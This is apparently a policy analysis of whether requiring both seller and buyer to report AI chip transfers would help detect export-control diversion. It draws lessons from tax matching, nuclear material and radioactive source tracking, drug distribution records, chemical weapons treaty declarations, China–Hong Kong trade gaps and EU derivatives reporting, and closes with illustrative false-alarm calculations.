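Ecuador's tax authority made little use of its third-party records of firms' sales until 2011. Firms there list what they bought from each supplier to claim VAT deductions. By adding up these lists, together with card payments, customs data and bank records, the authority could estimate each firm's minimum revenue. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) found that in 24 percent of corporate tax returns, the firm had declared less revenue than third parties had reported.

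In 2011 and 2012 the authority emailed almost 8,000 firms about such discrepancies and asked them to correct old tax returns within ten business days. Only 10 to 20 percent did. Some emails didn't reach the right person, but most firms seem to have ignored the request, and legal constraints made it hard for the authority to prosecute them.

The first notices left out the amount of missing revenue, and firms that corrected their revenue afterwards added only 36 cents for every dollar of the discrepancy. Later notices gave the authority's figure, and firms then added 93 cents per dollar. Of the firms that filed a correction after seeing the figure, 36 percent matched it exactly.

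The firms also raised their declared costs, by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue they declared. A firm that declared another $100,000 of sales would typically have claimed another $96,000 of costs, leaving $4,000 of extra profit. Ecuadorian firms had to give 15 percent of their profit to employees and pay 25 percent tax on the rest, so the authority would have gained $850 in tax. Without the extra costs, it would have gained $21,250.

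Some of the costs may have been real, because a firm that hides sales may also hide the related purchases. But Carrillo and colleagues doubt that honest mistakes can explain the pattern. More than a quarter of the notified firms had originally declared no revenue, and firms tended to add costs that were hard to check, most often "Other Administrative Costs".

A chip company could respond to a notice in much the same way. Suppose the Singaporean distributor reports selling 800 chips and the Malaysian cloud company reports receiving 720. If officials tell the cloud company that 80 chips are missing, it can add 80 to its filing and later report 80 as broken. The filings would match, but officials still wouldn't know where the chips were. They should treat a corrected filing as a reason to inspect, and require proof before removing a broken chip from the registry.

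They would also learn more by asking the cloud company for every serial number it received, without revealing which ones were in dispute. In Ecuador, firms that knew the tax authority's figure tended to report that same figure, even though it was only a minimum.

### When both parties file on the same event

Most tax matching compares a form about one payment with a return covering a whole year. Alimony is closer to a chip sale reported by both sides, because each former spouse enters the same payment on their own return. Under American divorce agreements made before 2019, the payer can generally deduct alimony, and the recipient must declare it as income. The payer must also give the recipient's Social Security number, so the IRS can find the recipient's return.

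The two returns often did not match. In 2014 the Treasury's inspector general published an audit of about 568,000 returns for 2010 that claimed the deduction. In 47 percent of cases, the recipient had declared a different amount or none at all, and the deductions exceeded the declared income by more than $2.3 billion. The IRS examined a small number of these returns but had no general procedure for the rest.

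The payer had a reason to claim too much, and the recipient had a reason to declare too little. Neither had much to fear, because the IRS rarely compared their returns. Their opposed interests made false returns easier to detect but didn't make either of them honest, and somebody still had to follow up the mismatch and find out which of them was lying.

The sale of a business can also require both the buyer and the seller to attach Form 8594 to their tax returns, naming the other party and showing how they divided the price among different kinds of assets. The buyer usually wants to put more of the price on equipment, which it can deduct quickly, while the seller may prefer goodwill, on which it often pays a lower tax rate. The IRS can compare the two forms. If the Malaysian cloud company were an American business and sold its whole operation, the form would record the value of its equipment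 but not the serial numbers of its 800 chips.

India tried two-sided filing when it introduced its national goods and services tax in July 2017. Sellers were supposed to upload their invoices, and buyers to file their own return accepting or correcting those invoices and adding any that were missing. The government suspended the buyer's return within months, after businesses struggled with the paperwork and the online system.

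India later used the buyer's interest in another way. Since 2022, buyers have generally been able to deduct tax only on invoices that their sellers have reported. Buyers therefore have a reason to make sure their sellers report, and they do not have to file a second report themselves. But an honest buyer can lose its deduction because of the seller's mistake.

### When a chip sale has opposed interests

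The seller and buyer of chips can also have opposed interests, but their incentives are the reverse of those under VAT. A seller avoiding VAT wants to report too few sales, while a chip seller has a reason to report too many if it stops being responsible for the chips it reports as sold. The buyer has a reason to report too few, because it becomes responsible for the chips it reports receiving.

Suppose the distributor has 100 servers, delivers 90 to the cloud company and secretly sends ten to China. Under a seller-only rule, it could report that all 100 went to Malaysia. If the cloud company also had to file, it would report 90, because otherwise it would have to account for ten servers it never received. The conflicting filings would lead officials to the distributor.

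This works only if the cloud company expects someone to count its servers. If it thinks an inspection is unlikely, it risks little by confirming a false number as a favour to its supplier, and a shell company that plans to disappear risks even less.

Opposed interests can also lead the buyer to report a sale when the seller does not. If the cloud company must be the recorded holder to claim warranty repairs or resell its servers, it will want the sale in the registry, just as a firm in Chile wants a receipt. A distributor that tried to hide the sale would then risk being exposed by its own customer.

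A Chinese company that knowingly buys smuggled chips wants the sale hidden as much as the seller does. Like a shopper who doesn't need a receipt, it has no reason to want a record of the sale, and it would also be worse off if the sale were discovered. Under VAT, business buyers have a reason to report purchases because they can deduct the tax on them, but a buyer of smuggled chips has no similar legal incentive.

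A chip authority also can't rely on VAT to supply the missing incentive, because exports are usually free of VAT, as Pomeranz notes. When the distributor in Singapore sells to the cloud company in Malaysia, it doesn't charge the tax that would normally give them opposing interests. Export controls are mainly meant to police these cross-border sales.

A chip sale is more like a wage payment when one party is a large company with little to gain from hiding it. Nvidia's sales to server makers are like this, and a large bank's purchase of used servers from a small dealer would be too. In the bank's case, the buyer's report would be more valuable than the seller's, because the dealer may be careless or have something to hide.

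Officials would also need a way to make companies answer their questions. The IRS can assess tax against someone who never replies, but BIS has no remedy that simple against a Malaysian company with no American assets. Chile's tax authority withholds refunds until a firm explains its discrepancies. If a company wanted more chips, BIS could similarly hold up its next shipment.

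## What have paired reports shown for nuclear material, drugs and cross-border trade?

Nuclear regulators have an easier job than tax authorities, which have to deal with anyone who earns or pays money. A company needs a licence to hold enriched uranium, so the regulator knows every lawful holder before the first shipment leaves. A company that doesn't report can lose the licence it depends on.

### One shipment of uranium

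The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires both the shipper and the receiver to file Form 741 when one licence holder sends another a gram or more of plutonium, uranium-233 or uranium-235. The NRC's *Instructions for Completing Nuclear Material Transaction Reports*, last revised in 2020, explain each box on the form. Both reports go to a national database that the NRC shares with the Department of Energy.

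Suppose an enrichment plant sends ten cylinders of low-enriched uranium to a fuel factory on a Monday. The plant must file a report by close of business on Tuesday, giving its own code and the factory's, the shipping date, a name for each batch, and the type and weight of the material. It also sends the factory a copy.

The plant has to number its shipments to the factory consecutively. If the database holds reports on shipments 41 and 43 but not 42, officials can tell that a report is missing, even when neither company has filed one. A chip registry could copy this at almost no cost. The numbering would reveal forgotten reports, but a smuggler could leave the secret shipment unnumbered and give number 42 to the next lawful one.

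The factory has ten days from the cylinders' arrival to file its half, which must have the same number of lines as the plant's and the same material type on each line. It enters code B if it accepts the plant's weights, code E if it is reporting its own measurements of the uranium, or code N if the cylinders have arrived but measuring them will take longer. With code N, the factory has up to 60 days for low-enriched uranium, or 45 for highly enriched uranium.

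Only code E gives officials a second measurement. With code B, they learn only that the shipment arrived and that the factory didn't object to the plant's weights. A chip rule could make the same distinction by requiring the cloud company to state whether it read the serial numbers off the hardware or copied them from the packing list. A clerk who copied them might still claim to have read them off the hardware, but the company would then have made a false statement that an inspector could check.

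Even when two companies measure a uranium shipment honestly, their results rarely agree exactly. The NRC requires companies to resolve a difference if it is statistically significant, which means too large for ordinary measurement error to explain easily. Suppose the plant's measurement of the whole shipment has a standard error of 0.3 kilograms and the factory's has one of 0.4. If the errors are independent, the difference between the two measurements has a standard error of √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5 kilograms. Measurement error could easily produce a difference of 0.6 kilograms, but it would almost never produce one of 2 kilograms, which is four standard errors.

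To resolve a significant difference, the companies typically check the individual items, the seals and the gross weights, and measure the material again if necessary. They have to correct the root cause as well as the number, which is stricter than the rule Ecuador's tax authority applied to firms that simply adopted its figure. Either company can file a correction, and the other can then file its agreement.

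Chip reports should be easier to reconcile because chips can be counted exactly. If the distributor reports 800 chips and the cloud company reports 799, measurement error can't explain the missing one.

The shipper and the receiver each file a report only when both are in the United States. A company that imports uranium fills in both halves of the form, using information from the foreign shipper. The eCFR has the same rule for storage sites that receive spent fuel from abroad. When a company exports uranium, the database generates the receiver's half from the shipper's figures. If the foreign company's figures turn out to differ significantly, the American shipper must report those too.

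The database can therefore contain two matching halves of a record when only one company has filed. If a chip registry recorded sales this way whenever the distributor in Singapore shipped to Malaysia, its records would look most consistent for the cross-border sales that most need checking.

### Radioactive sources with serial numbers

Sealed radioactive sources are more like chips than bulk uranium is. They are capsules of radioactive material that hospitals use to treat cancer and engineers use to inspect welds. A final rule in the Federal Register (2006) required manufacturers to give each of the more dangerous sources a unique serial number. Licence holders must report when they make, transfer, receive, take apart or dispose of one, so the seller and the buyer each report an ordinary sale. The current rule in the eCFR requires these reports by the close of the next business day.

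Licence holders must also check the register against their actual stock every year, which can reveal that a source has gone missing without a transfer report.

The register, called the National Source Tracking System, has tracked more than 77,000 sources, according to the NRC. It follows each one until it is disposed of or exported, or has decayed enough to be of no concern. PolicyRisk's *Government Asks* (2025), a summary of an NRC notice, lists 17,825 reports a year from 977 licence holders, taking 2,181 hours. That is about seven minutes a report, compared with the NRC's estimate of an hour and a quarter for Form 741. A chip report would probably be closer to the source report, since it would consist mostly of serial numbers and wouldn't need anyone to measure enrichment.

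According to Nextgov's *IG* (2006), the NRC's inspector general warned that the planned system might be inadequate because the analysis behind it relied on unreliable data from an interim database. The system opened in December 2008. A later audit on the NRC website found that it met its basic operational requirements and processed about 200 transactions a day. This finding is about whether the system works, so it is weak evidence of how often licence holders file late or mistype a serial number.

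Filing online required special credentials, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC’s Deployment of the National Source Tracking System* recommended that the agency consider other ways of providing them. Licence holders could also report by fax, email or post. Paper reports probably lead to errors, because somebody has to retype the serial numbers.

The register covers the two most dangerous categories of radioactive source. GAO recommended adding the third, and the NRC at first neither agreed nor disagreed. Somebody who bought enough category 3 sources could collect as much radioactive material as one category 2 source contains, without any of the purchases appearing in the register. A smuggler could similarly avoid a threshold of 100 chips by making several smaller purchases.

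### Where drug reports stop

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tracks certain controlled drugs through a database, ARCOS. Manufacturers and distributors report what they acquire and what they pass on. When a manufacturer sells oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, to a wholesaler, both companies report the sale. Only the wholesaler reports its sale to a pharmacy, because pharmacies don't report to ARCOS, so the database doesn't show what pharmacies give to patients.

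Suppose a wholesaler sells 200,000 oxycodone tablets a year to a pharmacy in a small town and reports every sale correctly. The pharmacy then sells most of them to people with forged prescriptions. The ARCOS reports are complete and consistent, but officials can still notice that the pharmacy is buying far more than a small town should need. They know its name and address because the wholesaler had to report both.

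The DEA compiles "targeting packages" from ARCOS data to help its investigators. In 2019 the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA couldn't do this for many drugs because ARCOS didn't cover them. The missing drugs included some opioids in Schedule III, all opioids in Schedules IV and V (the less tightly controlled classes), and benzodiazepines, which are sedatives that people often take with opioids. The inspector general concluded that the DEA was "ill-equipped" to monitor ordering patterns for all pharmaceutical opioids.

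If a chip rule exempted the second-hand dealer's dozen customers from filing, they would be in a similar position to pharmacies. Officials would have the dealer's report on each sale, but no report of what the customers did with the chips afterwards.

### When the two filers are in different countries

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compares governments' reports of nuclear shipments and receipts, a process it calls transit matching. According to *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016), the IAEA handled about 900,000 transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were transfers within or between countries. Its software could automatically match about 95 percent of the transfers within countries but only 25 percent of those between countries.

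The IAEA's staff have to examine by hand what the software can't pair. Many of the problems are mundane, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the material sent abroad went missing. A receiver may give a batch a new name, or report its own measured weight where the software needs the shipper's. An exporter may enter the code of a foreign plant that has closed. In one case that the researchers used as an exercise, a ship broke down and returned to port after the exporting country had already reported the shipment.

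Different legal duties cause mismatches too. The recognised nuclear-weapon states report some transfers voluntarily, so the shipper's government may report a transfer while the receiver's government chooses not to. The IAEA then has a report with no match, although neither government has broken a rule.

Gilligan and colleagues recommend that receivers first report the shipper's batch name and weight, then file corrections. This makes matching easier, but the receiver's first report partly copies the shipper's, so only the correction adds an independent measurement. A chip registry could avoid this problem by giving each sale a reference number for both companies to copy and requiring each company to read the serial numbers itself.

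Some foreign transfers stay unmatched for years or even decades, and they get harder to resolve over time. The researchers suggest that each government set up a permanent email address for queries about them, so that the IAEA doesn't lose its contact when an official changes jobs. They also want governments to deal directly with their main trading partners.

The gap between 95 and 25 percent is good evidence that borders make matching harder, since the same agency is comparing the same general kind of material in both cases. Within one country, a single authority can set the codes and question both companies. Domestic transfers may also be simpler in other ways, so the border may not explain the whole gap.

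### Chemicals that both countries declare

The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires both the exporting and the importing country to report. It divides chemicals into three main lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 chemicals have few uses except as weapons, Schedule 2 chemicals have some industrial uses, and factories use Schedule 3 chemicals in large amounts. Governments send their declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

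The reports for Schedule 1 chemicals match almost perfectly. OPCW (2025) counted 29 transfers in 2023, and both the sending and receiving countries had reported 28 of them. Only the receiving country reported the remaining one, so a rule that relied on senders would have missed it.

The results for Schedules 2 and 3 are much worse. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives figures for 2019 that are almost the same as the OPCW's for 2023:

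| Year of trade | Transfers declared | Above the declaration threshold | With a discrepancy | Share of those above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1,603 | 817 | 581 | 71% |
| 2023 | 1,613 | 807 | 567 | 70% |

Declarations for these chemicals are harder to match partly because governments declare yearly totals. If German companies send 40 shipments of a chemical to Brazil in a year, Germany and Brazil each declare one total. An error in recording one large shipment can make the totals disagree, and nobody can tell from the totals which shipment caused it.

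OPCW's *Guidance for Completing the Transfer Discrepancies Reply Form* (2022) calls drafting errors one of the most frequent causes of discrepancies. Officials confuse kilograms with tonnes, or litres with kilograms. They also misread "1,500 tonnes", which means one and a half tonnes in some countries and one thousand five hundred in others. For a mixture, they may declare the weight of the whole drum instead of the weight of the controlled chemical in it.

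Other discrepancies arise even when both sides have their facts right. If a shipment leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter declares it in one year and the importer in the next, so their records differ for both years. An exporter may name a country where the ship stopped on the way as the destination. A government may not declare chemicals that pass through one of its free ports because it doesn't know about them.

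Thresholds can also make the two countries' reports disagree. For many Schedule 2 chemicals, a country must declare its trade if the yearly total is over one tonne, but some governments wrongly apply that limit to each company. If one company exports 1.2 tonnes and two others export 0.7 tonnes each to the same foreign buyer, an exporting government that makes this mistake declares only 1.2 tonnes, while the importing government declares 2.6.

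A chip rule with a threshold of 100 chips per company would have the same flaw. It would exempt the second-hand dealer's customers, so the registry would receive many unpaired filings from a dealer that had done nothing wrong.

The OPCW asks governments to explain their discrepancies, but even a successful explanation can leave chemicals unaccounted for. In one of its examples, country A declares exports of 55 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical to country B, which declares imports of 20. Country A discovers that 20 of its 55 tonnes were a different chemical, and lowers its figure to 35. The remaining difference of 15 tonnes is below the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3, so the OPCW no longer counts it as a discrepancy. A government that checks its records and finds no error can answer "not identified", and if the other government does the same, the discrepancy remains.

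Late reports add to the confusion. In 2024, only 76 of the 102 countries that sent in yearly declarations met the deadline. OPCW (2026) lists 72 countries that met the March 2026 deadline.

Neither the OPCW's counts nor its list of causes shows how many discrepancies conceal diversion. According to the OPCW's *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017), governments most often attributed the 2015 discrepancies to differences in national rules and in how they collected their data. Those explanations are a poor guide to deliberate evasion because they come from the governments themselves. But with discrepancies in 70 percent of the larger transfers every year, a real diversion would be easy to overlook.

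### Why some reports match so well

The same treaty and inspectors cover Schedule 1 and Schedule 3 chemicals, so the difference in their results must have other causes. Only 17 countries declared Schedule 1 transfers for 2023, while 124 took part in Schedule 3 trade. Governments report each Schedule 1 transfer separately, and there are so few transfers that officials can follow up on every missing report. Since all these conditions differ at once, the figures can't show which matters most.

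AI chips have some of the same advantages. A clerk can count them, even inside a server, without the kind of measurement a chemist needs to find the concentration of a mixture. Each chip can have its own serial number, and companies could report each sale separately.

But companies would still need a shared definition of a transfer. If the distributor counts servers and the cloud company counts accelerators, they will report 100 and 800 for the same shipment. They could also disagree about the date, or about whether a warehouse in a free-trade zone has "received" chips that are only passing through. BIS could prevent much of this by giving both companies the same form and definitions, whichever country they were in. The OPCW, by contrast, depends on national governments to collect the data, and those governments don't all follow its rules in the same way.

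The number of filers is harder to control, because used chips could end up with thousands of small companies. Nuclear regulators limit who can receive material by making sellers check the buyer's licence before a transfer. A chip rule could similarly allow sales only to companies already registered with the authority, although a front company could still register. Honest sellers would refuse unregistered buyers, and every buyer would know about the rule before receiving its first chip.

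### What mismatches revealed about smuggling into China

Trade records that match badly can still help detect cheating if the mismatches are larger where somebody has more to gain. Fisman and Wei (2004) used this idea in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* to study goods going from Hong Kong to mainland China. An importer in China owed tariffs and value-added tax on what it declared to Chinese customs. The exporter in Hong Kong didn't owe those taxes, so it had less reason to lie in its declaration.

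For each product, Fisman and Wei compared the exports that Hong Kong recorded with the imports that China recorded. They used data for 1998, when China kept the same tariffs all year. After they removed products with missing data, inconsistent tax rates or hardly any direct trade, they had 1,663 products. They measured what they called the evasion gap:

gap = ln(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − ln(imports recorded by China)

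They found that each extra percentage point of tax went with a gap about 3 percent larger. Suppose Hong Kong records $10 million of exports of some product and China records $8 million of imports. If the tax were ten points higher and exports stayed the same, the estimate implies that China would record about $5.9 million. According to NBER, evasion rose sharply once rates passed the median of 34 percent.

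Ordinary errors were large too. Goods from other places that passed through Hong Kong were worth more than five times as much as its direct exports, and Chinese customs seems to have recorded some of them as coming from Hong Kong. As a result, China typically recorded more than Hong Kong did, so the average gap across products was negative and showed no sign of smuggling.

The link with tax rates is much harder to explain by careless recording. China charged the same tariff whether goods came from Hong Kong or only passed through it, so there was no obvious reason for this kind of error to be worse for heavily taxed products. Fisman and Wei also got similar results when they compared changes in tax rates between 1997 and 1998 with changes in the gap.

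Much of the cheating seems to have consisted of declaring a heavily taxed product as a similar one with a lower tax. In 1996, the highest and lowest tax rates within narrow categories of furniture differed by 20 percentage points on average, and the gap between reported exports and imports was 64 percent higher for the products with the highest rates. After China introduced a uniform rate for furniture in 1997, the difference in the gaps fell to about 3 percent, apparently because importers no longer gained anything by declaring one kind of furniture as another.

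The study is strong evidence that importers evaded tax on a large scale, but it can't identify individual dishonest importers or shipments. Customs officers could have used the figures to decide which products to check first, though they would still have had to open the containers.

BIS could use the same method on chip filings by comparing how often sellers' and buyers' reports disagree for banned chips and for similar chips that companies may sell to China freely. If honest mistakes caused all the mismatches, the two rates should be about the same. A much higher rate for the banned chips would suggest diversion.

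The route goods take can also point to evasion. In *Offshoring Tariff Evasion*, Fisman, Moustakerski and Wei (2005) found that the share of China-bound goods sent through Hong Kong, rather than directly to the mainland, was higher for products with higher Chinese tariffs. The detour brought no legal tax saving, so they explain the pattern by importers finding it easier to evade tariffs that way. If banned chips passed through more resellers or countries than similar unrestricted chips, BIS would have reason to ask why, even if every pair of filings agreed.

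## Why did Europe's two-sided derivatives reporting produce so many mismatches?

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks made many of these contracts privately, and regulators had little idea how much each bank stood to lose if another failed. In 2009 the G20 countries agreed that firms should report private derivatives to trade repositories, which collect the reports and pass them to the authorities.

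In the European Union (EU), the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) made both parties report each contract, starting in 2014. American rules mostly put the duty on one party, usually the bank or other dealer. *Call for evidence On a comprehensive approach* (2025), by the EU's financial markets regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), describes the two-sided duty as "unique to the EU". It also mentions an American alternative to comparing two parties' reports, which is to make firms audit their reports against their internal records.

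Only Europe can count mismatches, because the United States requires just one party to report each contract. If an American dealer reports a $50 million contract as $5 million, there is no second report to compare it with. The European figures are good evidence of how two-sided reporting goes wrong, but they can't show whether Europe's data are better or worse than America's.

### One swap, two reports

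Suppose a French bank and a Dutch insurer agree a ten-year interest-rate swap on €50 million. The bank will pay the insurer a fixed rate of interest on that amount, and the insurer will pay the bank a variable rate. Both must report the swap to a repository by the end of the next business day.

Repositories first try to pair the two reports using a unique transaction identifier (UTI), a code that should belong to this swap alone. They then check whether details such as the amount, end date and current value match. Finberg (2025), writing for the data company S&P Global, notes that ESMA had stressed both steps to firms before it changed the reporting format in 2024.

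Pairing works only if both parties use the same code, so one of them has to create it and send it to the other in time. If the bank's code arrives late, the insurer might file under its own code. The repositories would then hold two accurate reports that they couldn't pair, and an official adding up the market might count one €50 million swap as two.

An unpaired report can therefore mean that the other party never filed, or that it filed under a different code. In a hypothetical example, firms make 1,000 trades. In 20 of them, only one party reports, and in another 100, both parties report but use different codes. The repositories receive 1,980 reports and can't pair 220 of them, or 11 percent. Only 20 of those 220 are unpaired because the other party didn't report.

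Matching is harder than pairing because some details keep changing. The swap's value changes whenever interest rates move, and the bank and the insurer may value it with different models or use prices from different times of day. Repositories tolerate small differences in some fields, but a ten-year swap lasts about 2,500 working days, which gives the two firms many chances to disagree or forget an update.

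### How many reports paired and matched

Officials published little about these problems at first. The earliest official matching rate seems to have emerged only after the news site Risk.net made a freedom of information request. FX Markets' *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%* reported the rate as 40 percent and called it better than some had feared.

A senior ESMA officer warned that sending data to a repository was not enough to meet the legal duty, and that firms also had to take steps to make their reports pair and match, according to GlobalCapital's *Bürgenstock*.

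In April 2024 the EU introduced a new reporting format, with a common template for all repositories and standard codes for products. ESMA's *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026) gives the share of records with various problems since then:

| Problem | Mid-2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired reports | About 30% | About 10–12% |
| Discrepancies in outstanding trades | About 30% | About 10–12% |
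| Discrepancies in outstanding positions (combined balances from several trades) | About 55% | About 10–12% |
| Outdated valuations | 25% | Under 5% |
| Blank or abnormal end dates | About 11% | About 2% |

The unpaired share is much lower than the 60 percent of trades that repositories once failed to match, but the two figures measure different things. The 60 percent counts trades whose details didn't properly agree, while the unpaired share counts reports without a partner. Paired reports can still disagree about details such as the amount.

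Some of the improvement since mid-2024 probably reflects a high rejection rate at the start. Firms had just changed their systems, and repositories initially rejected about 20 percent of submissions at the level of individual fields, according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication. That rate fell to between 1 and 2.5 percent over the year. If a repository rejects the insurer's report, the bank's report may have nothing to match until the insurer corrects its own.

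ESMA also had 18 national authorities contact 86 reporting firms about 228 of the worst problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half in 149 of those cases, or 65 percent. ESMA credits much of this to the follow-up, although there was no comparison group of firms that were not contacted.

Repositories received 13.8 billion records of new trades and later changes in 2025, according to ESMA's *2025 Report on Quality and Use of Data webinar* (2026). On an average day they held about 35 million records of open contracts. If 10 to 12 percent of those were unpaired, officials would have had around 4 million reports to explain.

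### Why honest firms filed different reports

A bank and an insurer have good reason to agree about the terms of a swap, because each expects the other to pay what it owes. A separate part of EMIR requires firms to compare their books with each other to manage the risk of nonpayment. Many of the mismatches therefore probably came from the reporting rather than from real disputes over the contracts.

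According to the responses in ESMA's *Interim Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026), the two parties often don't coordinate the values they report. In other cases, they agree on a value only after a repository has found a mismatch, and the correction "does not necessarily reflect the economic reality". A match after a correction may only show that one party copied the other, just as the firms in Ecuador adopted the tax authority's figure.

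ESMA also found many trades that only one party had reported. Non-financial companies, such as manufacturers and airlines, make up about 55 percent of the firms that must report but account for less than 10 percent of reported trades, according to ESMA's *Final Report On the Call for Evidence* (2026). A company that buys one currency contract a year may not know it has to report the contract, or may forget how.

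The design of the form causes mismatches too. One field asks for the name of an underlying index in free text, so two clerks can correctly describe the same index in different words. ESMA now wants supervisors to be more lenient about differences in that field. Missing valuations have been harder to fix. They peaked at over 25 percent of records in spring 2025 and were still around 10 percent at the end of the year.

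When the repositories find a discrepancy, somebody has to work out who caused it. If the French bank reports 200 open trades with the Dutch insurer and the insurer reports 190, officials can't tell from the totals which firm is wrong, so the French and Dutch authorities may both have to question the firms. In 2024, authorities across the EU imposed only two sanctions or similar measures for breaches of the reporting duty.

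### The case for one report and the case for two

In 2025, ESMA asked how to simplify reporting and received 108 responses. Firms said the greatest cost of the two-sided duty was reconciliation, which means finding out why two reports differ and correcting them. This requires staff and software, and the burden falls disproportionately on small firms.

The total cost is uncertain. Deloitte surveyed 30 organisations for ESMA, which scaled up the results to the whole industry in three ways and got estimates of €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year. An earlier study suggested €1 billion to €4 billion. But both ranges cover the reporting rules for securities trades and securities lending as well as those for derivatives. The firms gave Deloitte too little information to compare the long-term costs and benefits of changing the two-sided duty alone.

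ESMA attributes these costs mainly to how the rules are designed, including the two-sided duty, and less to the volume of data. Besides the 13.8 billion derivatives records, firms reported about 9.2 billion securities transactions in 2025. Even if these records accounted for the whole €4.2 billion, each would cost about 18 cents on average. A small company that reports five trades a year would pay far more per trade, because it still has to learn the rules.

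ISDA, the main trade association for derivatives, and three other industry groups listed the requirement that both sides report among the biggest causes of cost. They recommended switching to one-sided reporting, according to GFMA, a federation of financial trade associations. Most organisations that responded to ESMA agreed, and wanted the more sophisticated party to be responsible for reporting. Some argued that a second report adds little when one firm already files for both sides.

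Public authorities strongly opposed the change to one-sided reporting. With two independent reports, they can notice when one is missing or when the two give different terms, and they can track risks more reliably as they pass between firms. Opponents also warned that the change would make regulators more dependent on a few large firms, and that new checks to replace the second report might use up some of the savings.

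The industry sees the mismatches as evidence that two-sided reporting is expensive and works badly. A supervisor could reply that many of the errors would still exist under a one-sided rule, but nobody would see them. ESMA itself accepts that low pairing and matching rates have undermined the purpose of having two reports. An official facing millions of unexplained differences can't easily pick out the few that matter.

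The data have still been useful. According to ESMA, national supervisors checked them almost daily during the energy crisis of 2022 and 2023, and used them in 2023 to look for exposure to troubled American regional banks. Neither example shows how much the second report contributed, since supervisors could have done some of this work with only one side's report. Poor data quality also remains a "significant impediment" to the European Central Bank's use of the data.

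### Letting the bank report for its customer

The EU has already moved partway towards having one filer. Since 2020, a financial firm that makes a private derivatives contract with a small non-financial company has had to report for both. The financial firm is "solely responsible, and legally liable" for the report. The company must still supply any details that the financial firm can't reasonably be expected to have, and is responsible for their accuracy.

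In July 2026, ESMA recommended extending this arrangement to non-financial companies of any size when they trade with a financial firm. It also proposed that repositories stop comparing reports when one party files for both. For trades between two financial firms, ESMA would decide later which was the "most sophisticated", and might let both keep reporting some or all of the details.

ESMA rejected a full switch to one-sided reporting because authorities would lose independent information about each trade. Its own proposal has the same disadvantage on a smaller scale. When a bank writes both halves of a report, the halves should agree, but the customer's half is no longer an independent check. If ESMA's figures are right, the compromise makes sense because it would relieve more than half of the firms of reporting while removing the independent check from less than a tenth of the trades.

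None of this is law yet. ESMA also wants to merge the three sets of reporting rules into one system, which it thinks could cut running costs by 22 to 24 percent. If legislators finish their work by mid-2028, ESMA expects the system to be ready in the second half of 2031. *Report once* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that critics expect little benefit from the merger and think it won't fit with one-sided reporting. A week later, *Lifeline keeps Europe’s hopes afloat for single-sided reporting* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the industry might still get the one-sided rule it wanted.

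### Which of these problems chips would have

The biggest difference between chips and swaps is that a chip has a serial number before anyone sells it. A swap is only an agreement, and the bank and the insurer might make several similar ones on the same day. If they use different codes for the same swap, officials have to guess which reports belong together. Even if the Singaporean distributor and the Malaysian cloud company used different reference numbers for their sale, a computer could still match their reports by the 800 serial numbers, the company names and a rough date.

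That would make an unpaired filing more informative. In the invented example of 1,000 trades, a second search by serial number could pair most or all of the 200 reports with different codes, so officials could concentrate on the 20 whose partners were really missing. The search would work only if both companies reported the accelerators' own serial numbers.

Valuations wouldn't cause mismatches in a chip registry, because the parties wouldn't have to report what a chip is worth each day. A sale of 800 chips needs one report from each party, while a swap may need updates for ten years. A returned or resold chip would need new reports, but most chips would probably change hands only a few times. Clerks would also have fewer fields to fill in, and the authority could replace free text with lists of approved product names and company numbers.

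Timing would still matter, since the distributor's servers leave Singapore before they arrive in Malaysia. Small firms' ignorance of the rule would matter too, since the second-hand dealer's dozen customers are much like a manufacturer that buys one currency contract a year. The dealer could file for them, as a European bank does for its small customers, but officials would then have only the dealer's account of the sale.

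The authority would also have to work out which sales should have two reports. EMIR covers trades between an EU firm and a foreign one, but only the EU firm has to report under it. A repository that expected a second report from every foreign firm would flag many trades where nobody had broken the rule. BIS would have the same problem if it required reports from the distributor but couldn't impose the duty on a buyer in another country. It would also have no second report on some of the cross-border sales it most wanted to check.

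Europe's experience is a better guide to honest mistakes than to smuggling. The French bank and the Dutch insurer both want a record of their swap because each may need to prove what the other owes, but a smuggler and its customer may want no record. A low mismatch rate for chips would therefore be weak evidence that little diversion was happening, since both parties might leave the sales most likely to involve it out of their reports.

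## How many false alarms and how much extra work would two filings bring for chips?

Honest companies make mistakes on forms, and a second filing adds another chance for error. Nobody has measured how often two filings on AI chips would disagree, so the error rates below are illustrative.

Suppose 10,000 transfers take place in a year and both parties have to report each one. In 50 of them, one party hides the transfer by not filing. In the other 9,950, both parties file, but 2 percent of filings contain an error that breaks the match, such as a wrong company number. Two filings on an honest transfer match only if both are right, so the share that fails is:

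1 − 0.98² = 0.0396, or 3.96 percent

Officials get about 394 false alarms along with the 50 real cases. Of the 444 alerts, only 11 percent are real.

That is still far better than choosing transfers at random. Only one transfer in 200 involves concealment, but one alert in nine does.

An error rate of 2 percent may be optimistic. It would leave 3.96 percent of reports unpaired, but at least a tenth of Europe's derivatives reports were unpaired in late 2025. The Swedish cattle figure was closer, at about 4 percent after researchers loosened the matching key. If honest buyers also forgot to file one time in 20, officials would have more than 900 alerts, of which about 5 percent would be real.

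The share of real alerts also depends on how many companies are hiding something:

| Filings with an error | 5 concealed transfers | 50 concealed | 500 concealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% of alerts are real | 34% | 84% |
| 2% | 1% | 11% | 57% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 5% | 35% |

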